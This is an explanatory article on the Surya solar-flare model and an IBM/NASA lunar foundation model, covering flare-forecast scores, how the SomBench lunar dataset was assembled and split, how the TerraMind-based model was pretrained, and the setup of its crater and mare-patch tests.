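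The researchers compared Surya with three other models. All four predict flares of class M or X within 24 hours. ARENA, the researchers' own network, examines cut-outs of active regions. A small ResNet18 takes an image of the whole solar disk, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. P-CNN divides the disk into tiles, and its scores come from an earlier paper.

| Model | TSS | HSS | Flaring periods caught | Correct warnings |
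|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-CNN | 0.58 | 0.42 | 82% | 39% |
| ResNet18, whole disk | 0.52 | 0.34 | 81% | 34% |
| ARENA | 0.51 | 0.30 | 87% | 31% |
| Surya | 0.48 | 0.46 | 57% | 54% |

Surya has the lowest TSS and the highest HSS because it gives fewer warnings. It misses 43% of the flaring periods, but more than half of its warnings are correct. Lowering its probability threshold for a warning would catch more flares but cause more false alarms, so the ranking partly depends on each model's threshold. An astronaut who needs time to reach shelter might prefer ARENA because it misses fewer flares, despite its many false alarms.

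The published rates imply that a large flare followed about one in six observations. A forecaster who never issued a warning would have been right about 83% of the time, compared with about 84% for Surya, which is another reason to distrust gains in accuracy.

Bauer and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled. The training data and its preparation differ, and each of the other three models averages the predictions of five networks, while Surya is a single network. Scores also depend on the period tested. For 2017 to 2024, ARENA's TSS was 0.61 and 47% of its warnings were correct. For 2017 alone, when flares were rarer, its TSS was 0.69 but only 28% of its warnings were correct. With those caveats, Surya's scores are close to those in its own paper, so its flare forecasts seem to carry over to the new cycle. The scores do not show that Surya is clearly better than smaller,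 specialised models.

Surya's developers have since concentrated on helping others use it. *Surya Flare Forecasting Models*, a release from Georgia State University, offers versions fine-tuned for flares of different strengths, along with the baselines. In *Surya FM a foundation model in heliophysics* (2026), Muñoz-Jaramillo called the model "competitive" in every application tested so far, a more modest description than the announcements gave. He presented Surya as a test of whether large models that many scientists can reuse are worth the cost of training. The team also ran a training workshop because, he argued, most solar scientists lack the time and skills to build AI systems. In the practical sessions, more than 30 people worked on 13 applications from nine institutions.

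The corrected SDO images released with Surya may prove as useful as the model. Bauer and colleagues used them to train ARENA, which has about 11 million parameters.

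## Preparing the lunar data: SomBench

Surya's developers used data from two instruments on one satellite, but for the Moon the team had to combine data from ten instruments on four missions, the oldest of which ended in 1999. *SomBench* (Patil, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dataset, which has 32 layers that line up on the same maps. Juan Bernabé-Moreno of IBM told Engadget that a lack of suitably organised data was one reason nobody had built a comprehensive lunar model before. He also suggested that the dataset may matter more than the model in the long run, since newer AI models replace older ones.

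### Four missions and ten instruments

| Mission | Years of data | Main measurements in SomBench | Pixel size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO), NASA | Since 2009 | Images from the Narrow Angle Camera (NAC) and Wide Angle Camera (WAC), elevation, temperature, radar | 1 m to 15 km |
| Kaguya, also called SELENE, Japan | 2007–2009 | Elevation from stereo images, brightness in visible and near-infrared light, minerals | 60 m to 1 km |
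| Gravity Recovery and Interior Laboratory (GRAIL), NASA | 2011–2012 | Gravity | 20 km |
| Lunar Prospector, NASA | 1998–1999 | Hydrogen near the surface | 15 km |

LRO carries five of the ten instruments: the two cameras, a laser altimeter, the Diviner radiometer and the Mini-RF radar. Diviner measures the heat the surface gives off. At night, rocks stay warm longer than dust, so its data also show how rocky the ground is. Mini-RF sends out radio waves 12.6 cm long and responds to roughness at about that scale. Lunar Prospector measured neutrons, which are scarcer where the soil contains hydrogen, a possible sign of water.

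Announcements of the lunar model and The Next Web's *IBM and NASA release an open-source lunar foundation model* mention nine instruments. The difference may come from the two LRO cameras, which belong to one package and could count as a single instrument. A Reuters report on the release attributes all four missions to NASA, but NASA credits Kaguya to Japan's space agency.

LRO alone has returned nearly two petabytes of data. The maps differ so much in scale that one pixel of the gravity map is as wide as 20,000 NAC pixels. They also use different projections, or ways of drawing a curved surface on a flat grid. One common projection spaces latitude and longitude evenly, so a round crater at 60 degrees north looks twice as wide as it is tall. Polar maps use another projection, in which the same crater looks round. Stacking the two maps without converting them to the same projection would match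 the crater's rim in one with its floor in the other.

Most earlier machine-learning studies of the Moon avoided these problems by using a single instrument or a few hand-picked regions. According to Patil and colleagues, this made the studies' results hard to compare.

### How sunlight changes the images

A place on the Moon has about two weeks of sunlight followed by two weeks of darkness. There is almost no air to scatter light into the shadows, so they are black and sharp-edged, and the shadowed pixels contain almost no information about the ground. IBM Research's *A rough guide for going back to the Moon* explains that the Sun never rises far above the horizon near the poles, so shadows there are always long.

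Scientists describe the Sun's height by the incidence angle, which is 0° when the Sun is directly overhead and 90° when it is on the horizon. On level ground, the length of a shadow is

shadow length = height × tan(incidence angle)

A crater rim 100 metres high casts a 58-metre shadow at an incidence angle of 30° and a 567-metre shadow at 80°, which is longer than the width of a NAC tile. Two images of the same crater under different lighting can therefore look less alike than images of two different craters under the same lighting. Patil and colleagues warn that a model can learn the lighting instead of the geology.

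Shadows from low sunlight bring out ridges and crater rims, so one of the WAC maps in SomBench combines images taken at incidence angles of about 55° to 75°. Another adjusts the brightness of every pixel to a standard angle of 30°, which makes it easier to compare the composition of different areas.

The individual camera images keep their original lighting, and many show the same ground with the Sun in different positions. Each tile comes with the incidence angle, the camera's viewing angle, the angle between the Sun and the camera, and the Sun's direction. Researchers can use these values to check whether a model fails under particular lighting, or give them to the model as input, as the lunar model's developers did.

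### Choosing the camera images

The NAC has taken almost three million images and the WAC more than 1.2 million. The team removed images taken at night and images with a quality warning, then grouped the rest by ranges of incidence angle, latitude, longitude and the direction of the Sun along the ground. One group might contain images of a particular block of the far side with a low Sun in the west. The team dropped groups with fewer than 50 images and drew a stratified sample of 4,000 from the others. It did this separately for each camera.

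A stratified sample ensures variety but keeps each group's share of the original collection, so conditions that are common in the archive remain common in the sample. For Prithvi-EO-2.0, the developers instead deliberately gave cities and mixed landscapes a larger share than they have on Earth.

The lunar team made a similar adjustment by adding images of features that interest scientists, such as swirls (bright, curving markings), volcanic ash deposits and rock melted by impacts. These additions make up 52,110 of the 63,468 WAC images selected, while the stratified sample makes up only 6%. About 7,300 more WAC images cover ten sites that LRO has photographed repeatedly to study the effect of lighting.

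### Calibration and map projection

The images come from the archive as raw sensor readings. The ISIS software package attaches the camera's position and viewing geometry to each image, converts the readings into calibrated brightness values and reduces a known echo between columns of the detector. A second package, the Ames Stereo Pipeline, fits the image to an elevation model to correct the distortion caused by viewing hills and crater walls at an angle.

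The software then draws each image in a standard lunar map zone. McClernan, Dennis and colleagues designed these zones for astronauts navigating on the surface, and describe them in *Lunar Grid Systems, Coordinate Systems, and Map Projections for the Artemis Missions* (2025). There are 90 Lunar Transverse Mercator zones between 82° south and 82° north, each 8° of longitude wide and ending at the equator. Round craters stay nearly round within each zone. Two other maps cover the poles.

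SomBench also contains finished maps made by the instrument teams or other researchers, including the maps of minerals, gravity and temperature. The SomBench team redrew these in the same zones without recalculating their contents.

### One WAC tile and one NAC tile

The next stage cuts the camera images into tiles and attaches the other layers. For a WAC image away from the poles, it works as follows:

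1. A window of 512 by 512 pixels moves across the image. At 100 metres per pixel, it covers 51.2 by 51.2 km.
2. If the visible image, the ultraviolet image and the elevation map have no gaps inside the window, the software accepts the tile and moves the window on by its full width. Otherwise it moves the window by 120 pixels and tries again.
3. The software identifies the tile's map zone and discards the tile if it crosses into another zone.
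4. It cuts every other layer to the exact edges of the tile. Ultraviolet pixels are originally 500 metres wide, and 51,200 / 500 = 102.4, so the software rounds to 102 pixels and stretches each to 501.96 metres. The corners of the ultraviolet and visible images then coincide.
5. It limits values to a physically possible range, such as 0° to 90° for slopes, and leaves gaps empty. If more than 90% of a layer is missing, it records that layer as absent.
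6. It saves each layer in a separate file and adds the tile's location, lighting and available layers to a catalogue.

A NAC tile goes through nearly the same steps. It also has 512 by 512 pixels, but each pixel is one metre wide, so the tile is 512 metres across. A WAC tile covers 10,000 times the area. Only the NAC image itself has to be free of gaps. The software also attaches an elevation map with 3-metre pixels, which the LRO camera team calculated from pairs of NAC images taken at different angles.

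The table shows how many pixels each layer contributes along one side of the two tiles.

| Layer | Original pixel size | WAC tile, 51.2 km | NAC tile, 512 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 100 m (WAC) or 1 m (NAC) | 512 | 512 |
| Elevation from NAC pairs | 3 m | None | 171 |
| Elevation from LRO and Kaguya | 60 m | 853 | 9 |
| Night-time temperature anomaly | 240 m | 213 | 2 |
| Surface roughness | 1 km | 51 | 1 |
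| Temperature through the lunar day | 15 km | 3 | 1 |
| Gravity | 20 km | 3 | 1 |

Alignment adds no detail to the coarse layers. The single gravity value in a NAC tile describes an area far larger than the tile, and the next tile has almost the same value. A model can use such values to identify the kind of region a tile covers, but not to distinguish one small crater from another.

Temperature needs an extra step because it depends on the time of day. The layer contains 24 maps, one for every 15° of the Sun's path around the Moon. The software finds the map whose Sun position is closest to the Sun's position when the camera took the image, and adds a copy as a 25th map.

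### Missing data

Leaving gaps empty prevents a model from treating estimates as measurements. If the software filled missing radar values with zeros, for example, the area would look like very smooth ground. This would happen often, because radar data are missing from about 40% of the average tile in both tracks.

The rules are looser near the poles, where complete images are rare. There, the software accepts a tile if the camera image contains any valid data. Even so, layers that exist only for the poles, such as permanent shadow and the depth at which ice would be stable, appear in fewer than 1% of tiles. That is roughly proportional, since the two polar maps cover only about 1% of the Moon's surface, but it means a model trains on few examples from the areas where scientists are looking for ice.

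The 15-km temperature maps came to SomBench with gaps already filled by interpolation between observations taken at different times of day. The interpolation left artefacts, particularly around dawn and dusk, that a model cannot distinguish from real temperatures.

### Nearly two million tiles, unevenly spread

SomBench keeps the tiles in two tracks, one built around each camera.

| | WAC track | NAC track |
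|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 963,609 | 1,000,113 |
| Source images | 54,080 | 1,107 |
| Average tiles per image | 18 | 903 |
| Combined area of the tiles | About 67 times the Moon's surface | About 0.7% of the Moon's surface |

The areas in the last row are the number of tiles multiplied by the area of each tile, divided by the Moon's surface area of about 38 million square kilometres. They count the same ground once for every tile it appears in. The WAC track covers most places many times over, while the NAC track covers less than 0.7% of the Moon.

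The team selected 11,302 NAC images but built tiles from only 1,107 of them. Of these, 675 show the ten sites that LRO has photographed repeatedly, including the Apollo 11 and Apollo 17 landing sites. The other 432 are mosaics that match the 3-metre elevation maps. This track does not include the stratified sample of 4,000 NAC images.

The NAC track is restricted to places with matching elevation maps to avoid position errors. According to Fraccaro and colleagues, the recorded position of an ordinary NAC image can be wrong by tens of metres. An error of 30 metres would shift the image by 30 pixels relative to the 3-metre elevation map, enough to place a small crater beside its own depression. In a WAC image, the same error is less than a third of a pixel. Avoiding these errors in the NAC track lets a model learn how shadows relate to the shape of the ground.

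Fraccaro and colleagues describe the pretraining data as globally distributed, which is accurate for the WAC track. The NAC track has narrower coverage. Its sites are scattered across the Moon and include varied terrain, but more than 60% of the source images come from only ten places. A million tiles from so few sites contain much less variety than a million from all over the Moon would, although the repeated images show how the same ground looks under different lighting.

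The two papers differ on some totals. Patil and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 42.48 terabytes, while Fraccaro and colleagues give about 53, including 51.4 for the WAC track. Both report the same number of tiles and about 43 million files, but they describe different file formats, which could explain the difference in size. Fraccaro and colleagues also count 1,095 NAC images instead of 1,107. NASA now lists SomBench as "NASA Lunar FM Bench".

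SomBench's total size is a poor guide to how much information it holds, because when several images show the same ground, the software saves a new copy of the elevation, gravity and other maps for each one. Patil and colleagues point out that SomBench is more than 150 times the size of Moonstone, another lunar dataset, but these copies account for some of the difference.

### Splitting the Moon by zone

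Repeated images also make it easy to contaminate the test data. Suppose four WAC images show the same crater, and the team randomly assigns 80% of all tiles to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. If one of the four tiles is in the test set, each of the other three has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so in the other 99.2% of cases the model trains on a crater that it is later tested on.

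The shadows might differ between the images, but the elevation map would be almost the same. At the Apollo 11 site, which has 99 NAC images, a random split would almost certainly create such an overlap.

The team assigned each of the 90 map zones to a single set, so all four images of the crater are in the same one. Any NAC images of the crater are in that set too, because the two tracks share the same assignments. The team discarded tiles that cross a boundary so that no strip of ground appears in more than one set. It divided the two polar maps into separate areas in the same way.

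Whole zones contain different numbers of tiles, so the final proportions missed the 80/10/10 target slightly.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAC track | 78.3% | 12.0% | 9.7% |
| NAC track | 75.1% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The NAC track is further off because its images cluster at a few sites, and one heavily photographed site can add many tiles to a zone's set.

According to the two papers, the Moon was divided into wedges to prevent data leakage, but Bernabé-Moreno gave Engadget a different reason. He said conventional training, in which the model reconstructs hidden parts of an image, had been a "complete disaster" because so many craters look alike, and that separating the wedges solved the problem. His explanation is less convincing because a different split would not make a hidden crater easier to predict.

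Neighbouring zones are still somewhat similar, because a lava plain can continue across a boundary and one pixel of the gravity map can cover ground on both sides. This is a much smaller problem than having the same crater in both sets. Anyone who pretrains a new model on SomBench also has to exclude the test zones, or the model's scores on test tasks drawn from those zones will not be comparable.

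### Errors that alignment cannot remove

Layers on the same grid may not show exactly the same ground. Maps made with different estimates of a spacecraft's path can be offset from each other, and the Moon has only a few reflectors that scientists can use as precisely known reference points. Even carefully matched maps can be wrong by tens of metres. Patil and colleagues advise users who need precise locations to compare several images and avoid quoting coordinates with more decimal places than the data support.

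The 32 layers are also not all independent measurements. Slope and the direction it faces are calculated from the elevation map, the Kaguya mineral maps are calculated from brightness, and the map of where ice would be stable combines Diviner temperatures with a thermal model. An error in one layer can therefore reappear in others. The titanium map, for example, relies on the ratio between ultraviolet and visible light, which is known to be less reliable on material thrown out by a recent impact. A model that predicts one such layer from another may have learned only the formula that connects them and nothing new about the Moon.

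## Pretraining the lunar model

Fraccaro and colleagues based the lunar model on TerraMind, an Earth-observation model that IBM and the European Space Agency released in 2025, rather than on Prithvi or Surya. They kept TerraMind's architecture and training method but trained the lunar model from scratch on SomBench.

### Why the team chose TerraMind

Prithvi-EO takes six bands as input and Surya takes 13 channels, but the layers in a lunar tile depend on its camera and on which other instruments covered the area. According to IBM Research, the team wanted an architecture that could align such different measurements, and TerraMind is good at learning how they relate and at filling in missing or noisy values.

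*TerraMind* (Jakubik, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on about nine million samples from around the Earth. Each combines aligned layers such as optical and radar images, elevation, land cover and a vegetation index. The version of TerraMind closest in size to the lunar model, with its encoder frozen, averaged a mean IoU of 58.4% across nine Earth-observation datasets. U-Nets trained separately for each dataset averaged 57.6%, and Prithvi-EO-1.0 averaged 51.0%.

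TerraMind's method comes from 4M, which researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne and Apple developed for everyday photographs. In *4M*, Mizrahi, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on several kinds of data at once helps. They pretrained one network on photographs alone and another of the same size on photographs with captions, depth maps, object outlines and other layers. When fine-tuned to label every pixel in a scene, the network trained on photographs alone reached a mean IoU of 38.3%, and the other reached 50.1%. However, other neural networks had generated the extra layers, so some of the gain came from what those networks had already learned. The lunar layers are measurements or calculations based on them, so a model trained on them can't gain in this way.

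Fraccaro and colleagues also had a reason to avoid Prithvi-EO's method of predicting raw pixels. The brightness of a lunar pixel depends more on the Sun and the camera than on differences in the surface, and the images contain noise. A model trained to predict pixel values has to use capacity to reproduce exact shadow edges and random noise, which reveal little about the ground.

Squared error would also favour blurry predictions, as it does in Surya, whenever a hidden crater's exact position is uncertain. TerraMind instead predicts patches as codes from a fixed list, and it can divide its probability among several plausible codes. Juan Bernabé-Moreno described a problem with look-alike craters, and this approach may address it more directly than dividing the Moon into wedges. The team has not published a comparison of the two kinds of target on lunar data.

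The design changed during development. In 2025 the team described a model called Soma, built on data from LRO alone. Like the released model, Soma learned by predicting hidden tokens across images and elevation maps, but it combined the different scales with resolution-aware patch embeddings and "lightweight spectral blocks". Fraccaro and colleagues describe the released model as a standard transformer that has neither feature and adds data from three more missions. Surya also has spectral blocks, but they may have become unnecessary for the lunar model, since a lunar sample has at most a few thousand tokens, compared with Surya's 65,536. For Soma, the team considered lighting angles and location when choosing varied test sites, whereas the released model takes them as input.

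### Turning patches into codes

Before training the main model, the team trained nine tokenizers, one for each layer that the model handles as an image. The WAC track has five, for visible light, ultraviolet, elevation, slope and aspect (the direction a slope faces). The NAC track has four, for the camera image, elevation, slope and aspect.

A tokenizer replaces each patch of 16 by 16 pixels with one whole number. Its encoder first condenses the patch to five numbers, and then a method called finite scalar quantization rounds each of them to one of a few allowed values. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, give a small example with three numbers and three levels each. For an odd number of levels L, the rounded value is

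ẑ = round( ⌊L/2⌋ × tanh(z) )

where z is the encoder's output, tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ⌊L/2⌋ is half of L rounded down. With L = 3, every result is −1, 0 or 1. If the encoder produces 0.9, −0.2 and −1.4, tanh turns them into about 0.72, −0.20 and −0.89, and rounding gives (1, 0, −1). That is one of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Numbering the combinations from 0 to 26 makes it code 21.

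The lunar tokenizers allow 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5 levels for the five numbers, which multiply to give 15,360 possible codes. Each visible-light patch of 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280 brightness values becomes one of these codes.

Rounding would normally block training, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The software avoids this by ignoring the rounding step when it calculates how to adjust the weights.

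An older method, vector quantization, learns the list of codes and replaces each patch's vector with the nearest entry. As the list grows, many entries go unused. In a test on generating photographs, Mentzer and colleagues found that a model with vector quantization used 81% of its codes and one with finite scalar quantization used all of them, but their images were almost equal in quality. For TerraMind, Jakubik and colleagues also found little difference in final quality, but finite scalar quantization made training more stable.

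Each tokenizer also has a decoder, which turns codes back into an image by gradually refining random noise. The tokenizer learns by making this reconstruction resemble the original. The team measured the resemblance using both squared error and a comparison of features that a small network pretrained on ImageNet extracts from the two images. Everyday photographs therefore had one indirect influence on the lunar model, even though its own weights started from random values.

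Compressing a patch so heavily loses detail. In one trial version of TerraMind's tokenizers, bridges over rivers disappeared from the reconstructions. Doubling the list to about 32,000 codes worsened the results by adding artefacts. On the Moon, a WAC patch covers 1.6 km, so a small crater could disappear in the same way. Fraccaro and colleagues give the training settings for all nine tokenizers but no reconstruction errors, so it is hard to judge how much small-scale detail survives. The model's encoder can still use the original pixels, so any lost detail is missing only from the codes.

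### Turning maps and metadata into words

The model's 11 modalities are the nine image layers and two sets of single values for each tile. One set has eight values that describe the camera image's location, lighting and viewing angle, and the other has 28 values from maps of properties such as gravity, rock abundance and titanium.

The software sorts each value into an interval and writes the interval as a short string. A tile centred at 87.49° longitude, for example, gets the string "C_LON=87.25->87.50". Longitude intervals are 0.25° wide, or about 7.6 km at the Moon's equator. A text tokenizer then assigns each string a single token.

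Each map value is an average over the whole tile, so most of SomBench's layers lose their spatial detail at this point. A WAC tile contains about 45,000 pixels of night-time temperature anomaly, but the model receives only their average. The paper's overview of the data includes radar and permanent shadow among the averaged layers, but its detailed list of map values omits both.

This affects one of the uses that IBM Research proposes, making a sharper map of lunar temperatures to help find ice or sites for a base. The model never trained on a temperature map as an image, so it has not learned how temperature varies within a tile. It would have to learn that during fine-tuning, from a detailed map or simulation.

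### One WAC sample

The team computed all the codes in advance to avoid running the tokenizers at every training step. Random crops would not have lined up with those codes, so the software takes each sample from a corner of the 512-pixel tile.

1. The crop measures 256 by 256 pixels, which is 25.6 km across at 100 metres per pixel.
2. The software divides it into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 patches per image layer.
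3. The five WAC layers give 5 × 256 = 1,280 patches. Each exists in two forms, as original pixel values and as a code.
4. The location, lighting and map values add up to 8 + 28 = 36 tokens. The sample therefore offers up to 1,280 + 1,280 + 36 = 2,596 possible inputs.
5. A random draw selects some of these as inputs and others as targets. The targets are always codes or text-like tokens, never pixel values.
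6. The encoder processes the inputs. The decoder receives the result with placeholders for the missing image codes, and assigns a probability to each of the 15,360 codes at every target position.
7. The software compares these probabilities with the correct codes and adjusts the weights.

A NAC sample works the same way but has four image layers, which together contain 1,024 patches. Its crop is 256 metres across, and each patch is 16 metres across.

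The draw in step 5 first decides what share of the inputs each modality gets, then picks tokens within it. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random fractions that add up to one:

f(p₁, …, p_M) = (1 / B(α)) × p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_M^(α_M − 1)

Here p₁ to p_M are the shares of the M modalities, and B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to one. If every α value is 1, all possible divisions are equally likely. Smaller values favour draws in which one or two modalities have nearly the whole share, while larger values favour even shares.

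Suppose the input budget is 200 tokens, and the draw gives 60% to visible light, 30% to elevation, 9.8% to slope and 0.2% to ultraviolet. The software then picks 120, 60 and 20 tokens from the first three. The ultraviolet share, 0.4 of a token, rounds to zero, so the model receives no ultraviolet input. Training on many such draws prepares the model for tiles with missing data. A separate draw sets the target shares. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that fixed budgets also keep the computation per training step from rising with every added modality. Fraccaro and colleagues do not state the budgets they used.

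The training loss is cross-entropy. For a single target it is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct code. A model that guesses at random gives each code a probability of 1/15,360, for a loss of 9.64. A probability of 10% for the correct code lowers the loss to 2.30, and 50% lowers it to 0.69. In the base version of TerraMind, the loss on new data was 2.19 for elevation but 5.67 for optical images and 7.84 for one type of radar image. No such figures are available for the lunar model.

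### Lighting and viewing angle as input

Fraccaro and colleagues made two main changes to TerraMind. One was to give the model the lighting and viewing geometry of each image, which Patil and colleagues warn can dominate the image's contrast. A standard vision transformer receives each patch's position in the image but must infer the Sun's position from the shadows. The archive already records the Sun's position, so learning to estimate it from pixels would waste part of the network's capacity.

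Four of the eight values are the angles that SomBench records with each tile, which describe the Sun's height and direction and the camera's position. The other four are the latitude and longitude of the tile's centre and of the point where the Sun is overhead. Every image comes with this information, so using it in a test does not reveal the answer.

Prithvi-EO-2.0 adds dates and locations to every token. The lunar model makes them separate tokens, which the software can hide and use as prediction targets. The model is therefore trained both to predict how a slope looks when the Sun is in a given position and to infer the Sun's position from the shadows.

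TerraMind already used coordinates as tokens, rounded to the nearest quarter of a degree. The lunar team added the positions of the Sun and the camera.

### Two scales in one network

The other main change was to train on NAC and WAC tiles together. At every step, each of the 16 processors independently picks a batch of either NAC or WAC tiles, and the software combines their results into a single adjustment of the weights. If both types were equally likely, all 16 would pick the same type only about once in 33,000 steps. Almost every adjustment therefore reflects both scales.

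Fraccaro and colleagues argue that a model trained on one scale at a time cannot learn how regional context and metre-scale detail constrain each other. Their own model can learn this only indirectly, because each sample contains either NAC or WAC layers, never both, so no sample pairs a boulder field with the wider landscape around it. The shared encoder and decoder link the two scales, as do the map values, which can indicate, for example, that a NAC tile lies in a titanium-rich area.

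Even so, sharing the network means that users need only one model for both cameras, and that patterns that look alike at both scales, such as the bright and shaded sides of a crater, need to be learned only once. But the two types of image also compete for the capacity of a fairly small network. Comparing the model with separate NAC and WAC versions would show which effect is stronger.

### Changing the patch size

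The model trained on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but the team used 8 by 8 patches for its downstream tests. Smaller patches preserve more detail but require more computation. With 8 by 8 patches, a 256-pixel image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches per layer instead of 256, and relating every patch to every other takes 16 times as many comparisons. In *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022), a vision transformer with 8-pixel patches classified 85.6% of its test photographs correctly, while one with 32-pixel patches classified 79.1% correctly with about an eighteenth of the computation.

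The first layer of the network has one weight for each pixel in a patch, so weights trained on 16-pixel patches do not fit 8-pixel patches, which have a quarter as many pixels. Shrinking the grid of weights as one would shrink a picture makes them fit, but the later layers would then receive much weaker signals than they were trained on. For example, if every pixel and weight equals 1, a 16-pixel patch produces a sum of 256 and an 8-pixel patch a sum of 64.

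FlexiViT's solution is to choose the new weights so that a resized patch produces the same result as the original. Let x be the original patch, B the matrix that resizes it, and ω the original weights. The new weights are

ω̂ = B(BᵀB)⁻¹ω

and applying them to the resized patch gives

(Bx)ᵀω̂ = xᵀBᵀB(BᵀB)⁻¹ω = xᵀω

This is exact when the patches get larger. When they get smaller, as in the lunar tests, resizing discards information and BᵀB has no inverse. The software then has to approximate using the pseudoinverse, and the network's accuracy declines gradually as the patches shrink. Fraccaro and colleagues do not say whether they use this formula or simpler interpolation.

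The original FlexiViT also trained with randomly chosen patch sizes from 8 to 48 pixels. Beyer and colleagues found that ordinary vision transformers quickly lose accuracy at sizes they have not trained on. The lunar team describes changing the size only during fine-tuning, so pretraining did not prepare its model for other sizes. Fine-tuning can make up for some of this, since Beyer and colleagues also found that ordinary networks adapt surprisingly well when fine-tuned on varied patch sizes. A frozen encoder cannot adapt, so any test that freezes the lunar encoder at 8 pixels measures the effect of the unfamiliar patch size as well as what the model learned from the Moon.

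### The cost of training

The encoder is a ViT-B, a standard medium-sized vision transformer with 12 layers. In 4M, an encoder of this size has 86 million parameters. The decoder also has 12 layers.

Training took 150,000 steps of 1,536 tiles each on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. This gave about 230 million samples from roughly 1.5 million training tiles, so each tile was used about 150 times on average. The run took 1,100 processor-hours, or 1.65 seconds per step.

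| Model | Processors | Processor-hours, final run |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar model | 16 H100 | About 1,100 |
| TerraMind, base size | 32 A100 | 4,608 or 9,216 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, 300M | 80 A100 | About 21,000 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, 600M | 240 A100 | About 58,000 |

TerraMind has two figures because its paper gives the training time as six days in the main text and twelve in the supplement. The H100 is a newer and faster processor than the A100, so an hour on one is not equivalent to an hour on the other. Even if an H100 were three times as fast as an A100, the lunar run would have needed less than a sixth of the computation of the smaller Prithvi-EO-2.0 model. The weather and solar models also used far more hardware, with 64 A100s for Prithvi WxC and 128 for Surya's main training stage.

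The lunar model took less compute to pretrain mainly because its encoder is small and processes only a sample of the tokens at each step. Preparing the codes in advance also moves some of the work out of the final run. Jakubik and colleagues describe training the tokenizers as computationally heavy, and the lunar tokenizer for visible light alone used 20 processors, more than the main model. Trial runs also add to the total. For TerraMind, all the pretraining experiments together took about 30,000 processor-hours, roughly three times as much as the final run. If the lunar project followed a similar pattern, it would have used several thousand processor-hours in total, still a small amount compared with the Prithvi-EO-2.0 runs.

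### What the model can generate

Because the model was trained to predict missing layers, it can also generate them. To check what it had learned, Fraccaro and colleagues gave it some layers of a tile and compared its predictions for the others with the real data. They present the comparisons as illustrative examples, without error statistics, and warn against treating the generated maps as scientific products. The model generates multiple layers one at a time, using each as input for the next. This keeps the layers consistent with one another, but an error in an early layer can affect later ones.

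In the easiest test, the model generated slope and aspect from elevation. Its maps closely matched the real ones at both scales, including crater rims and the direction of ridges. This is only a basic test, because a short formula can calculate both layers exactly from elevation.

Generating a visible-light image from elevation and lighting data was harder. The team tried it on two images of the same place. When the Sun was fairly low, the prediction looked much like the real image. When the Sun was close to the horizon, the prediction did not match the real image pixel for pixel, but the shadows fell in the right direction for the Sun's position. This suggests that the model uses the lighting tokens, though two images of one place are too few to show how reliably it does so.

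In the hardest check, the model started with only a visible-light image and generated everything else. It placed craters and ridges correctly on the elevation map but often got the overall height wrong, shifting the whole map up or down. Its estimates of gravity, roughness and night-time temperature anomaly were close to the true values in some cases, but other map values were further off. Latitude and longitude were frequently wrong by tens of degrees, and ten degrees of latitude on the Moon is about 300 km.

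These errors are understandable because shadows show how high a crater's rim stands above its floor, but not the crater's elevation relative to the rest of the Moon. Cratered plains thousands of kilometres apart can also look much alike. Fraccaro and colleagues attribute the errors to the lack of a direct link between local patterns and a global coordinate system.

TerraMind's results suggest that the tokenizers could be partly responsible for the height errors. When TerraMind generated elevation from optical images, it reproduced the shape of the land well but was off by 216 metres on average. Encoding and decoding real elevation maps, with no prediction, produced an average error of 171 metres on a related test set. If the lunar tokenizers behave the same way, they lose some height information before the main model makes a prediction, and more pretraining would not recover it.

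TerraMind also had trouble predicting locations. Given an image from a place outside its training data, it tended to return the coordinates of similar training images nearby. The lunar model's images have fewer features that indicate location, because the Moon has no cities, coastlines or vegetation to distinguish one region from another.

Users can still supply known coordinates and elevations as input. On its own, however, the pretrained model cannot locate a spacecraft from a photograph or measure absolute height. Fraccaro and colleagues think fine-tuning could teach it a global frame of reference, but they have not tried this.

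### The missing comparisons

The downstream tests include a random-initialisation control, which measures the effect of lunar pretraining as a whole, but they cannot show how much the lighting tokens or the joint training contributed. That would take ablations, in which researchers remove one feature at a time and repeat the training. Fraccaro and colleagues say they have not run these and list them as future work.

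They therefore claim only that the two changes are compatible with TerraMind's training method at a large scale. A plain TerraMind trained on the same tiles might do just as well, or lighting data might help at the poles, where the Sun is always low, but make little difference elsewhere.

Three more runs would settle much of this: one without the Sun and camera values, one with only WAC tiles and one with only NAC tiles. They could reuse the existing tokenizers and codes. If each took as long as the published run, all three would take about 3,300 processor-hours, or roughly nine days on the same 16 processors.

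## Testing the lunar model on craters and volcanic patches

Tests on labelled tasks can show whether the finished lunar model is useful, but the comparisons needed to tell which parts of its design help are still missing. Fraccaro and colleagues adapted the model to four tasks: finding craters at 100 metres per pixel, finding them at 1 metre per pixel, outlining irregular mare patches, and estimating where ice is likely near the poles. People marked the correct answers for the first three, whereas the ice task uses a calculated map.

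### One toolkit, different training settings

All the tests ran in TerraTorch, an open-source toolkit for adapting geospatial foundation models. It can pair any encoder with a choice of output networks. *TerraTorch* (2025) explains that users can set up a supported model by editing a configuration file instead of writing code. The toolkit has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to the AI Alliance, an open-source group that IBM co-founded. For the lunar tests, Fraccaro and colleagues added the datasets, patch resizing and a way to give the model new kinds of input.

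Within each task, the team kept the images, the data split, the loss and the score the same, and changed the encoder. Six baselines started from weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs:

- ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXtV2-B are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image.
- ViT-B, SwinV2-B and DaViT-B are transformers. ViT-B is the same size as the lunar encoder and learned by filling in masked patches. SwinV2-B, which Microsoft trained, mostly relates patches within small windows.

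Two controls started from random weights: a ResNet-50 and a copy of the lunar model. The team ran every combination with five random seeds.

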